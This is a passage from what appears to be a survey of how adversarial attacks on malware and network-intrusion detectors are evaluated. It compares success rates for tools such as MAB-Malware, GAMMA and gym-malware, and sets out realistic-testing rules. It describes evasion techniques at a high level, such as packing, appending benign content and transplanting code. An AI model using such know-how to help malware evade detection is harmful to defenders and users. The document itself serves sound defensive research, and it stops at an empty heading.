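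Training made the attack somewhat quicker. For three of the four sets, the trained software needed fewer changes per success than random choice did. For the adware, the median was 1.5 changes against 2.5. The software had learned which changes worked, but choosing changes at random usually exposed the same weakness within ten attempts.

Packing was the most common successful change in three of the sets, for both the trained and random versions of the software. Anderson and colleagues concluded that their model had trouble with packed files. Demetrio and colleagues later packed 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign programs and found that EMBER and MalConv generally scored both kinds as more suspicious. Gym-malware therefore found a weakness in the older model, and its success rate against that model is a poor guide to how well the attack would work against EMBER.

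Song and colleagues got a similar result when they ran gym-malware on their much larger sample of 5,000 files. Its success rate was almost identical with and without learning. They argue that it had too many possible sequences of changes to explore. It also rewarded every change in a successful sequence, including those that made no difference.

MAB-Malware compared its own method of choosing changes with random choice and with tree search, a common way of planning several moves ahead, while keeping the target and the available changes the same. Its method did much better than random choice, while tree search barely improved on random choice. This is good evidence that MAB-Malware's learning contributed to its success.

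The baseline for GAMMA is harder to interpret. Demetrio and colleagues compared GAMMA with adding random bytes, which had little effect on either model. But GAMMA adds content from benign programs, so the two attacks differ in both what they add and how they choose it. A fairer baseline would add randomly chosen pieces of the same benign content.

Such a baseline might do well. When GAMMA receives only the target's verdicts, every detected version counts as equally bad, so nothing guides the search until a version evades detection by chance. After that, the search mainly reduces the amount of added data. The 69% success rate on EMBER with 30 queries is therefore probably due much more to the benign content than to the genetic search.

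A random baseline can include files that the target missed before the attack. Suciu and colleagues report that random bytes succeeded up to 15% of the time in Kolosnjaji and colleagues' test, a result they could not reproduce. Kolosnjaji and colleagues' network missed about 15% of unaltered malware on average, so the random bytes may have had no effect. Random bytes never succeeded in Suciu and colleagues' own test, which used only files the target had detected before the attack.

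Training an attack against one target can make it less effective against another. Košťál and Jureček report that AMG's random version succeeded against commercial antivirus products 11.65% of the time, while its trained version succeeded 2.31% of the time. The trained version had learned what worked on EMBER, which apparently did not help against the antivirus products.

### What SecML Malware standardised

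Demetrio and colleagues published the code they used for GAMMA as SecML Malware, an open-source Python library. It contains white-box and black-box attacks on Windows malware detectors, along with a trained copy of MalConv. Researchers can run an attack without rebuilding it from a paper, the step that caused trouble when Suciu and colleagues tried to reproduce Kolosnjaji and colleagues' result.

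Everyone who uses the library runs the same attack code, which alters PE files in the same ways. Researchers who use the included copy of MalConv also attack the same trained weights. Each user still chooses the malware, benign content, budget, decision threshold and counting method, and is responsible for checking that the altered programs still work.

In *Not All Malware are Born Equally*, Mummaneni, Aryal and colleagues (2024) used the library's MalConv and white-box attacks on 13,971 malicious files from VirusTotal. At a threshold of 0.5, MalConv detected only 8,107 (58%) before any attack, and they attacked only those files. If they had counted all 13,971, the success rate would have been 42% before any file was modified.

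The paper's formula divides by the "total number of malware samples", but readers can learn only from the dataset description that this total excludes files the network missed.

The attack's settings also matter. Mummaneni and colleagues varied how strongly each step of one appending attack changes the added data, and its success rate ranged from 5% to 43% with the same library and network. They were looking for a good setting, but a researcher who kept a poor one would have concluded that MalConv was hard to evade.

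Song and colleagues also used SecML Malware to run GAMMA, so its low score in their tests can't be due to reimplementing the attack from its description. Sharing code removes one source of disagreement between teams, but their results still aren't comparable when they choose different files, content and settings.

### Which of these rates can be compared

Comparisons within a single test are the most reliable. Song and colleagues gave MAB-Malware, GAMMA and gym-malware the same files and target models, counted only detected files, and averaged five runs. Their finding that MAB-Malware did best and gym-malware worst is sound for the versions they ran. MAB-Malware also beat GAMMA in the MalwareTotal comparison, but the size of the gap differs so much between the two tests that neither figure should be taken as typical.

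MalwareTotal scored 98.67%, compared with 74.26% for GAMMA and 76.52% for MAB-Malware in similar time. MalwareTotal's developers ran this comparison and may have tuned their own tool more carefully than the others. Their code is available only on request, which makes the results harder to check independently.

The first table's figures for MalwareTotal (98.67%) and AMG (53.84%) come from separate tests, and Košťál and Jureček do not say whether the files, budgets or denominators matched, so the figures do not show that MalwareTotal is nearly twice as effective. Song and colleagues' rerun supports ranking MAB-Malware (74.4%) above gym-malware (24%), but the 50-point difference also reflects gym-malware's older target and its limit of 10 changes, compared with 60 attempts for MAB-Malware.

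"EMBER" may refer to different models in different papers. Demetrio and colleagues attacked a version with 2,381 features, the number in the 2018 edition. Song and colleagues describe one with 2,350 features, close to the number in the first version. However, Košťál and Jureček took what they identify as the 2018 model from the download package for MAB-Malware, Song and colleagues' attack tool. The description in the MAB-Malware paper may be wrong, or the package may have changed after the paper came out.

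The rates also don't account for differences in how many altered programs still worked. Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the files that had evaded detection, and only eight worked properly. When Song and colleagues tested gym-malware's changes one at a time, more than 60% of the resulting files failed to run or behaved differently. Some of gym-malware's successes may therefore have been broken programs, so its true rate could be below the published 10% to 24%. Song and colleagues rewrote most of the changes for MAB-Malware and checked the behaviour of each file that evaded detection.

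The best-supported finding is that MalConv is easier to evade than EMBER's boosted trees when each attack can query its target. GAMMA and MAB-Malware did better against MalConv in their developers' tests, and GAMMA did so again in Song and colleagues' rerun and on the newer files in the 2024 study. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* cites a reinforcement-learning attack that had access to the models' scores and succeeded 100% of the time on MalConv and 80% on EMBER. Different thresholds are unlikely to explain the pattern, because the two models had similar false positive rates in Demetrio and colleagues' test and in the 2024 study.

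## The case for realistic tests, 2019–2023

Researchers attacked PDF, Android and Windows classifiers for years without agreeing on what counts as a valid altered file. Some ran each altered file to check that it still worked, while others changed only feature lists. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out conditions for attacks on real objects of any kind. They estimated that only about 40 of more than 1,600 papers on attacking machine learning in the previous six years dealt with malware, and many of those changed only feature lists.

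### Four conditions for an altered program

Anyone who designs a problem-space attack should state:

- which changes the attacker can make, such as adding code to an app but never removing any
- which behaviour the altered program must keep, and which tests check it
- what would make the program look plausible to a person who inspects it
- which cleaning steps the changes must survive before the file reaches the classifier, such as the removal of unused code

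No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so "preserved behaviour" means passing a chosen set of tests. Checking plausibility is harder to automate and may need human judges.

Several earlier attacks meet only some of these conditions. Grosse and colleagues added to the Android manifest, and Kolosnjaji and colleagues appended bytes to Windows programs. A defender may be able to remove these additions by cleaning the file, which would restore the original file and the classifier's original verdict.

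### Why a feature list may match no program

Feature extraction software can turn a program into a list of numbers, but it usually cannot turn an altered list back into a program, because many programs may share one list and some lists match no program. Images are easier to alter because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

A real change also tends to alter features that the attacker did not mean to touch. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the result as

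features of the altered program = *x* + *δ* + *η*

where *x* is the original list, *δ* is the intended change and *η* is the side effects. Suppose a linear classifier scores a malicious app 0.6 above the threshold, and the attacker wants to add a feature with a weight of −0.8. In feature space the app now passes. But suppose the code that carries this feature also needs a permission with a weight of +0.3. The real change lowers the score by only 0.5, and the classifier still detects the app. With other code, the side effects might have helped the attacker.

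Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can succeed only if a feature-space attack exists under the limits that real programs place on the features. A feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack only if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change in a real program. A feature-space test can therefore rule an attack out, but it cannot show that a working program would evade the classifier.

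Ruling out an attack requires a thorough search, with limits at least as loose as those a real attacker faces. A cap of 10 or 20 changed features is often too tight, because one piece of added code can change many features at once.

### The attack on Drebin and its hardened version

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their approach on about 170,000 AndroZoo apps from 2017 and 2018, including 17,625 malicious ones. They attacked Drebin's linear classifier and the hardened version from Demontis and colleagues, which spreads its weights over many features. The attacker had full knowledge of both classifiers and copied code from benign apps into malicious ones, where the copied code never ran.

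Before the attack, Drebin detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set (90%), and the hardened classifier detected 4,108 (69%). After the attack, every detected app that the code-altering tool could process evaded the classifier that had caught it, an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The rate was the same whether the target was a score just past the threshold or one typical of benign apps.

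Evading the hardened classifier required adding more features, as its designers intended. But inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes, and the attacks on both classifiers changed measures such as app size by similar amounts. Counting changed features had therefore overestimated the extra work hardening would cause an attacker. At these thresholds, the hardened classifier also missed three times as much unaltered malware as the unhardened one.

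The 100% success rate excludes apps that crashed the tool. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the crashes to bugs in research software. Excluding those apps is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but an attacker with the same tool would succeed less often. They also installed and started each altered app on a simulated phone, which shows that the app was not badly damaged. The claim that it would still do harm, however, depends on the added code never running.

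They split the apps between training and testing at random, although several of them had criticised random splits in earlier work. They wanted to measure the effect of the attack alone, and newer test apps would have mixed it with the effect of malware's natural evolution. A random split also favours the defender, because a classifier is usually more confident about apps that resemble its training data.

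### Training on the future

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues made the earlier criticism in *TESSERACT* (2018). They collected 129,728 AndroZoo apps from 2014 to 2016, 10% of them malicious, and tested Drebin and MaMaDroid, a detector that models how an app's code calls Android's functions. The table shows the detectors' F1 scores when malware made up 10% of both the training and test apps.

| How they chose the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
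|---|---|---|
| All dates mixed at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training apps newer than the test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training apps older than the test apps | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row matches real use, where a detector must classify apps that did not exist when its developers trained it. Training on apps newer than the test apps gives the classifier an unfair advantage, much as a random split does.

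MaMaDroid scored twice as high when the benign and malicious apps came from different periods as in the realistic test. A classifier can separate such apps by age, for instance by whether they use functions that Android introduced after the malware appeared.

### Testing with too much malware

Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10% malware because estimates of its share among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%. A larger share raises the F1 score even if the classifier does not improve. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps:

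| 1,000 test apps | Malware caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious, 900 benign | 80 | 45 | 64% | 0.71 |
| 900 malicious, 100 benign | 720 | 5 | 99% | 0.89 |

MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 score of up to 0.99 in a test with 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even with the apps in chronological order. That is much higher than 0.32, but a program that labeled every app malicious would score 0.95 on the same test.

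The share of malware does not directly change an ASR, a true positive rate (TPR) or a false positive rate (FPR), because each covers only one class. Time order can change an ASR over detected files, because it affects which malicious files the detector catches before the attack.

### The TESSERACT rules and time-decay measure

Pendlebury and colleagues turned these findings into three rules for a test:

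1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The benign and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in the field.

The share of malware in the training set can differ, because developers may want to adjust it to catch more malware or raise fewer false alarms.

They also defined a measure called area under time (AUT), which averages a classifier's performance over successive test periods. If *f*(*k*) is the score in period *k* and there are *N* periods, then

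AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × the sum, for *k* = 1 to *N* − 1, of [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] ÷ 2

If a classifier's F1 scores in three successive months are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the midpoints between adjacent months are 0.8 and 0.6, and their average gives an AUT of 0.7. A classifier with a perfect F1 score every month would have an AUT of 1.

Pendlebury and colleagues trained three classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next 24 months. The AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that uses Drebin's features. The network scored highest overall, but Drebin did better in the first few months. An operator who retrains often might prefer Drebin, so the monthly scores are worth publishing alongside the average. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that retraining doesn't guarantee steady performance.

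### Ten pitfalls in 30 papers

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues looked for errors of this kind across security research. Daniel Arp had led the work on Drebin, and the team also included Pendlebury and Pierazzi. They chose 30 papers published at four leading security conferences over the previous ten years, and two reviewers checked each paper for ten pitfalls.

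The most common pitfall was sampling bias, where the data do not represent the inputs a detector would meet in use. It affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, which means training or tuning with information that would not be available in practice, affected 73%. More than half of the papers had an unsuitable model of the attacker, an evaluation confined to the laboratory or a poorly chosen performance measure. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of all instances.

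These percentages describe papers that the team picked as representative, so they may not hold for the whole field. The team contacted 135 reviewed authors, and all 49 who replied accepted that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls.

Four case studies measured the effect of such errors. In the Android study, Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 benign apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets, a mixture that researchers can easily produce by accident when they sample from AndroZoo. A classifier with Drebin's features caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%. One of its five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address of Google's store, so it had partly learned where apps came from. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the problem.

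The intrusion detection study examined Kitsune, a detector built from several neural networks, on a recording of the Mirai malware spreading through a small network. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets. A simple rule that counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6%. The comparison showed that the recorded attack was too noisy to justify a complicated detector.

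A simple model also did better in the study of software that finds vulnerable code. At an FPR of 2.9%, a linear classifier found 96.3% of the vulnerable samples, while the neural network VulDeePecker found 81.8%, apparently because it relied on incidental details such as the sizes of memory buffers. In the fourth study, two systems that identify programmers by their style lost 48% of their accuracy when the team removed unused template code from the test files. When the team retrained the systems without that code, they lost 6% to 7%.

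The team warns against removing files with uncertain labels from the test set, but two of their own earlier tests did this. *TESSERACT* and the attack on Drebin both left out apps that one to three antivirus products had flagged. Such apps made up about 13% of AndroZoo at the time of *TESSERACT*.

### What attackers do and can know

Pierazzi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew everything about the classifier, but many practitioners doubt that real attackers know this much. In his conference talk *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Hyrum Anderson (2021), one of EMBER's creators, contrasted more than 2,300 papers from six years of research with a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models.

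Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tactics, which is why security teams have given algorithmic attacks low priority. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no incident that involved gradients.

They then obtained data from a deep learning phishing detector in use at a security company. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages, so experts had to check them by hand. Most of the phishing pages among them looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. When Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small part of the rest, they found tricks that attackers have known for decades. The project site for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

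This is good evidence that simple tricks cause problems for a modern detector. It is much weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the sample contained only pages with scores near the threshold. A page altered very successfully would have received a clearly benign score, so no expert would have looked at it. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

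Their account of Facebook's spam detection shows that an outsider may be able to learn little. Several layers combine machine learning with other methods, and the first layers block large-scale activity such as repeated queries. The response depends on more than one layer and does not come immediately, so an attacker cannot easily tell which model caused it. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise observe that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is one part of a larger system.

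Network intrusion detectors are even harder to probe, because their operators do not design them for outsiders to query. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point and describes the most practical attack as blind changes, which need neither queries nor knowledge of the model. The target may also change during an attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that two earlier reviews of whether attacks are practical had not covered this.

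Research papers also do a poor job of measuring the resources an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their expertise. The number of queries is the usual measure, but it doesn't include the time people spent planning the attack. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human work.

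### The defence of feature-space and white-box tests

White-box tests can be justified even if real attackers don't compute gradients, because a security product should remain safe if its design leaks. Cryptographers call this rule Kerckhoffs's principle. Pierazzi and colleagues cite it to justify assuming an attacker with perfect knowledge, and Arp and colleagues recommend white-box tests where possible. An attack that rarely succeeds against a secret model may succeed more often once the model leaks.

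Gradients only make an attacker's search more efficient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who has no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping the best. The search is otherwise much the same, so a white-box test can use gradients to quickly reveal weaknesses that a patient attacker might find slowly without them.

Weak tests have repeatedly made defences look strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that one conference had accepted that year. Some merely made gradients useless to standard attacks, and adapted attacks got past seven of the nine. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi re-examined PAD-SMA on Android and found a similar result, which depended on the attacker having full knowledge of the defence.

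Feature-space tests are also easier to repeat and faster to run. Anyone can download the EMBER features and repeat an attack on them without handling live malware. For Windows malware, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the feature-space attack PGD needed 0.002 seconds per example, while AIMED, which modifies the program itself, needed 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, 10,000 examples take 20 seconds with PGD and more than five days with AIMED.

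These are strong reasons to run such tests, but Bostani and colleagues' Rubik experiments showed that the result is a worst case only for the kinds of change the attack can make. A low attack success rate in feature space, after a thorough search with loose limits, is good evidence of resistance to the changes the search covers. A high rate shows a possible weakness that testers still have to confirm with working files.

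### Whether cheap hardening stops real attacks

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) found that training a classifier on altered feature lists sometimes gave poor protection against real attacks, which alter the program itself. The study then identified conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. Leaving these features unchanged in the altered lists used for training removed much of the problem. Developers may therefore need only a few facts about what malware must keep, rather than thousands of working examples.

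Dyrmishi and colleagues compared hardening methods in three fields, using seven datasets. They trained classifiers on the output of unrealistic attacks that need little computation, then tested them against a realistic attack. To make the comparison fair, they generated the same number of training examples with the unrealistic and realistic methods.

| Field | Realistic attack | Effect of training on unrealistic examples |
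|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | FENCE, which changes traffic features within realistic limits | Effective protection |
| Text | TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms | Limited protection |
| Windows malware | AIMED, which modifies programs | Failed to protect |

Generating more unrealistic examples did not make up the difference for text or malware. To explain the results, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction in which each attack moved an input through feature space, and how far. They measured the distance as

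aggressiveness = distance from the original to the altered input ÷ distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified input of the class the attacker wants

A value of 1 means that the attack moved a malicious input by the distance to its nearest benign neighbour. Training on examples that took little compute to generate helped when they moved in similar directions to the realistic ones and about as far. For Windows malware, they moved in different directions and a much shorter distance, so the classifier learned to resist changes that AIMED does not make.

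In the botnet experiment, FENCE keeps its changes within the limits of real traffic, but it changes only features, not the traffic itself. The result therefore shows only that training on one kind of feature-space attack protects against another. Whether that training would stop altered traffic on a real network depends on how completely those limits describe what a computer can send.

Later results from Rubik on Android and from Li and colleagues on Windows also suggest that the overlap between attacks is the deciding factor. Developers can reasonably start training with examples that take little compute to generate, but they need a realistic attack to find out whether the training worked.

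### A checklist for a realistic test

Few tests can satisfy every item below, especially when the benign files are under copyright or the target is a commercial product. A partial test is still useful if the researchers state what is missing, because readers can then judge how far the result applies.

| Part of the test | Fix before the attack | Report with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Sources and dates, with benign and malicious files from the same periods | Number of files and families, the labelling rule, and any files left out |
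| Time order | Older files for training and newer ones for testing, or a random split to isolate the attack | The dates, the reason for a random split, and scores for each period |
| Class balance | A share of malware in the test set close to the share in the field | The share used and the source of the estimate |
| Target model | Exact weights, feature version and any retraining schedule | TPR and FPR on the test files before the attack |
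| Threshold | A value set on benign files outside the test set | The intended FPR and the actual one |
| Attacker's knowledge | Access to parameters, scores or verdicts, and awareness of any defence | Results for more than one level of knowledge |
| Permitted changes | The changes available and the cleaning steps they must survive | How many altered files failed to run, lost their malicious behaviour or crashed the tool |
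| Budget | Limits on queries, time and file growth | Success at several limits, with an estimate of human work |
| Baselines | A simple detector, and random changes within the same budget | Their results on the same files |
| Counting | The definition of success and the denominator | Raw counts before and after the attack |
| Repetition | The number of runs and their random seeds | The range of results across runs |

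## Intrusion detection datasets under examination, 2015–2026

Most public intrusion detection datasets reduce network traffic to rows of numbers, and researchers who attack detectors usually alter those rows instead of the traffic. For years they used NSL-KDD, which describes simulated traffic from 1998. Goldschmidt and Chudá examined 45 intrusion detection papers from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023 and found NSL-KDD in only three. The most used public datasets included UNSW-NB15 and the top-ranked CIC-IDS2017, which appeared in 29% of the papers. Most of the papers relied on traffic the researchers had collected themselves and seldom shared.

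### How researchers made the newer datasets

UNSW-NB15, from 2015, contains traffic from PerfectStorm, a commercial platform that imitates both normal use and attacks. It covers nine classes of attack, including worms, backdoors and denial of service, which floods or disables a machine. Researchers can download the packets, logs from the machines involved and 49 features per connection. Goldschmidt and Chudá criticise its documentation, which does not explain how the creators configured the attacks or which vulnerabilities those attacks exploited.

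The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded 40 hours of traffic for CIC-IDS2017 on a test network over five days. Software imitated users by following statistical profiles of normal behaviour. The attacks included the Heartbleed exploit, SQL injection and a botnet. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *CIC IDS2017* page, the release has packet captures for each day and, for every day but the first, labelled records in two versions. The version for machine learning leaves out identifying details such as IP addresses. A year later, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 used a similar scenario with hundreds of virtual machines in Amazon's cloud.

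N-BaIoT, from 2018, contains traffic from connected household and office devices such as cameras. It includes the devices' normal traffic and traffic recorded after they were infected, in a controlled network, with Mirai and BASHLITE, two malware families that turn such devices into botnets.

UNSW-NB15 and the two Canadian datasets describe flows. A flow is a series of packets that share the same source and destination addresses, ports and transport protocol, such as TCP or UDP. A basic record gives the flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction. CICFlowMeter, the program used to produce the Canadian datasets, calculates about 80 features, including the mean, maximum and standard deviation of packet size. Each row of N-BaIoT holds 115 running statistics about recent traffic, such as the average time between packets from one machine to another.

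### No common pretrained target

Researchers mostly train random forests, boosted trees or small neural networks on these records. Goldschmidt and Chudá report that simple tree-based models nearly match the best results and run much faster than complicated neural networks. The N-BaIoT paper uses autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal traffic and flag traffic they reproduce badly.

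Intrusion detection has no equivalent of the trained EMBER classifier, so each team usually trains its own target model. Only 23% of the 89 datasets in Goldschmidt and Chudá's survey come with fixed training and test splits. Attacks in two different papers on "a random forest on CIC-IDS2017" therefore probably targeted different models, trained and tested on different records.

A general-purpose model only partly fills this gap. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) used a released copy of TabPFN-2.5, a network pretrained to classify rows in tables of any kind. The network learns a new task from labelled examples supplied with each query, without changing its weights. In these tests, it received 2,000 labelled traffic records. Another team could download the same weights but would get a different detector if it supplied different records.

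### Faulty flows and wrong labels in CIC-IDS2017

In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) traced some of the dataset's problems to CICFlowMeter. In a normal TCP connection, each side sends a packet marked FIN when it has finished sending. CICFlowMeter originally ended a flow after the first FIN, even though the other side might still have been sending. The remaining packets could then become a second, very short record with misleading statistics. The repaired version no longer ends the flow at the first FIN.

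Users also reported duplicated packets and features, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels. Dataset creators commonly label every flow between an attacker and a victim during an attack as malicious, but some of those flows can be harmless exchanges or fragments left by faulty flow construction.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 records labeled malicious are harmless fragments. A classifier that correctly calls those 100 benign appears to miss 10% of the malicious traffic, so an attack success rate (ASR) over all 1,000 records starts at 10% before any record is altered. If the classifier has instead learned the wrong labels, the fragments count as detected attacks, and a small alteration that gets them past the classifier raises the ASR over detected records as well.

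Several teams published corrected data:

- Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, examined both Canadian datasets. They reran a repaired CICFlowMeter on the original packets and released their labelling and testing programs as *CNS2022 Code*.
- The makers of LYCOS-IDS2017 rewrote the feature extractor and applied it to the 2017 packets.
- Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, produced two versions with NFStream, a different program, using sounder rules for when a flow ends and how to label it.

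Correcting a dataset can raise a detector's measured accuracy by removing contradictory labels that no classifier could learn, or lower it by removing faults that made attacks easy to recognise. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* identifies faults in both the labels and the captured packets and concludes that they significantly affect detection results. Most of the CIC-IDS2017 users in Goldschmidt and Chudá's sample nevertheless worked with the original version. Attack success rates measured on the original and corrected versions should not be ranked together.

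### Duplicate records and giveaway features

Nassiri and colleagues found that 722,725 of the 1,772,641 N-BaIoT rows they loaded (about 41%) were exact duplicates, and removed them before drawing their samples. If the duplicates had remained, a random split would have left many test records with identical copies in the training set, so a classifier could have done well by memorising them. Duplicates also distort an ASR, because one successful alteration is counted again for every copy of the record.

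Some features can nearly separate attacks from benign traffic on their own. Each feature was tested with a single cut-off value on a random sample of up to 20,000 rows from each dataset. Seven CIC-IDS2017 features, all describing packet sizes, exceeded 97% accuracy. One N-BaIoT feature, an average of packet timing between two machines, reached 98.9%.

Goldschmidt and Chudá cite an earlier experiment in which classifiers given only the destination port reached 70% to 100% accuracy on popular datasets. The port mostly indicates which service a connection is for. If every attack in a dataset targets one service, the classifier can learn to recognize the port instead of the attack.

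Even after Nassiri and colleagues removed the giveaway features and duplicates, TabPFN-2.5 and the boosted-tree model XGBoost correctly classified 99.8% and 99.6% of unaltered CIC-IDS2017 records, with only 2,000 examples to learn from. The remaining features probably carry much of the same information, and checking one feature at a time cannot find combinations that reveal the label. Both models were about 99.9% accurate on N-BaIoT. High accuracy on either dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned what makes traffic dangerous.

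### Which features an attacker can change

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, describes three kinds of limit on altered records. The attacker cannot change some features. Others can take only certain values, such as whole numbers or 0 and 1. Some features also depend on each other, as when one is the sum of two others.

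The table applies these limits to an attacker who opens a connection to a victim's machine.

| Feature | What the attacker can do | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Packets and bytes sent | Add more, but send at least what the attack needs | Average packet size and bytes per second |
| Time between packets | Wait longer, but not beat the network's delay | Duration and packets per second |
| Protocol and destination port | Choose only those the targeted service accepts | Which flags and services are possible |
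| Packets and bytes received | Influence them only through the victim's replies | Totals and averages for the whole flow |
| Statistics over many connections | Influence only the attacker's own share | Records of other connections in the same period |

Four of the seven giveaway features in CIC-IDS2017 describe packets sent back to whoever opened the connection. When the target is a web server, these packets are the server's replies, so an attack on the classifier that sets these features freely assumes that the attacker controls how the victim's machine responds. This assumption is more reasonable for botnet traffic, where the same person may control both the infected device and the server that sends it commands.

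### A record that no connection could produce

Suppose a detector flags a TCP connection in which the attacker sent 10 packets totaling 1,200 bytes. A feature-space attack changes the record slightly in whatever direction lowers the detector's score, and the tester then rounds the features that must be whole numbers.

| Feature | Original | After the attack | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses TCP | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
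| Uses UDP | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Packets sent | 10 | 9.4 | 9 |
| Bytes sent | 1,200 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| Average packet size | 120 | 180 | 180 |
| Largest packet | 400 | 150 | 150 |

The detector may classify the new record as benign, but no connection could produce it. A flow cannot use TCP and UDP at once. Nine packets with an average size of 180 bytes would total 1,620 bytes, but the record lists 1,150. Its average packet size is also larger than its maximum.

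A tester could discard the record or repair it. If the repair keeps the 9 packets and 1,150 bytes, the average becomes about 128 bytes, so most of the intended increase disappears and the detector may flag the record again. An attacker who wanted an average of 180 bytes could add data to the 10 original packets, but the total would rise to 1,800 bytes. If the connection took the same time, the bytes per second would rise by half. Pierazzi and colleagues described such side effects for Android apps.

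### How many altered records are valid

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often standard attacks break such rules. They still used NSL-KDD, partly for its mixture of feature types. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers, ran seven attacks on the dataset's malicious records and filtered out altered records that violated their constraints. Up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid, depending on the attack.

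PGD and the related gradient methods FGSM and BIM were poorly suited to the task because they change every feature. JSMA was the most practical because it changes only a few. The Carlini–Wagner attack produced the smallest share of invalid records, probably because it searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

Filtering reduced what Grini and colleagues call severity by 52.49% to 99.84% for most of the seven attacks. If these are relative reductions, an attack that had succeeded on 90% of records would then succeed on 0.1% to 43%. The earlier *Protocol-Aware Auditing*, which repaired altered records instead of discarding them, found a much smaller effect, with PGD losing 15.8 percentage points for medium-sized changes. The datasets and rules differ, but the treatment of invalid records could explain part of the gap, since repairing a record instead of discarding it gives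 it another chance to evade detection.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on whether the denominator includes invalid records. If an attack produces 1,000 altered records, of which 200 are valid and 100 of those evade the detector, the ASR is 10% over all records and 50% over valid ones. The first rate describes how useful the attack tool is, and the second describes how well the detector handles traffic that could actually occur.

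The figure of 80.3% depends on the filter. The version Grini and colleagues print checks that a record has one protocol, that its service and connection status fit that protocol, and that yes-or-no features are 0 or 1. It does not compare totals with averages or check any other link between continuous features, so some records that pass may still be impossible. It also keeps only TCP records, so it would have rejected valid UDP records if the test included any.

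Grini and colleagues repeated the test with more complicated networks. On a convolutional network, PGD, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, which searches for a small change that crosses the decision boundary, produced no valid altered records. They interpret this as evidence that complicated networks resist attack better under realistic constraints. A simpler explanation is that these attacks don't enforce the constraints during the search, so their failure is weak evidence about how the network would handle an attack that enforces them from the start. Rounding caused similar false failures in the Android tests.

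Some researchers have built constraints into the search. In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) describe a version of JSMA that follows protocol rules as it chooses features, but object that its creators do not make clear how they enforced the rules or checked the results. They also criticise several white-box studies for not explaining how the altered records keep related features consistent. Without that explanation, a reader cannot tell whether a high ASR reflects a vulnerable detector or impossible records.

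### Transfer between intrusion detectors

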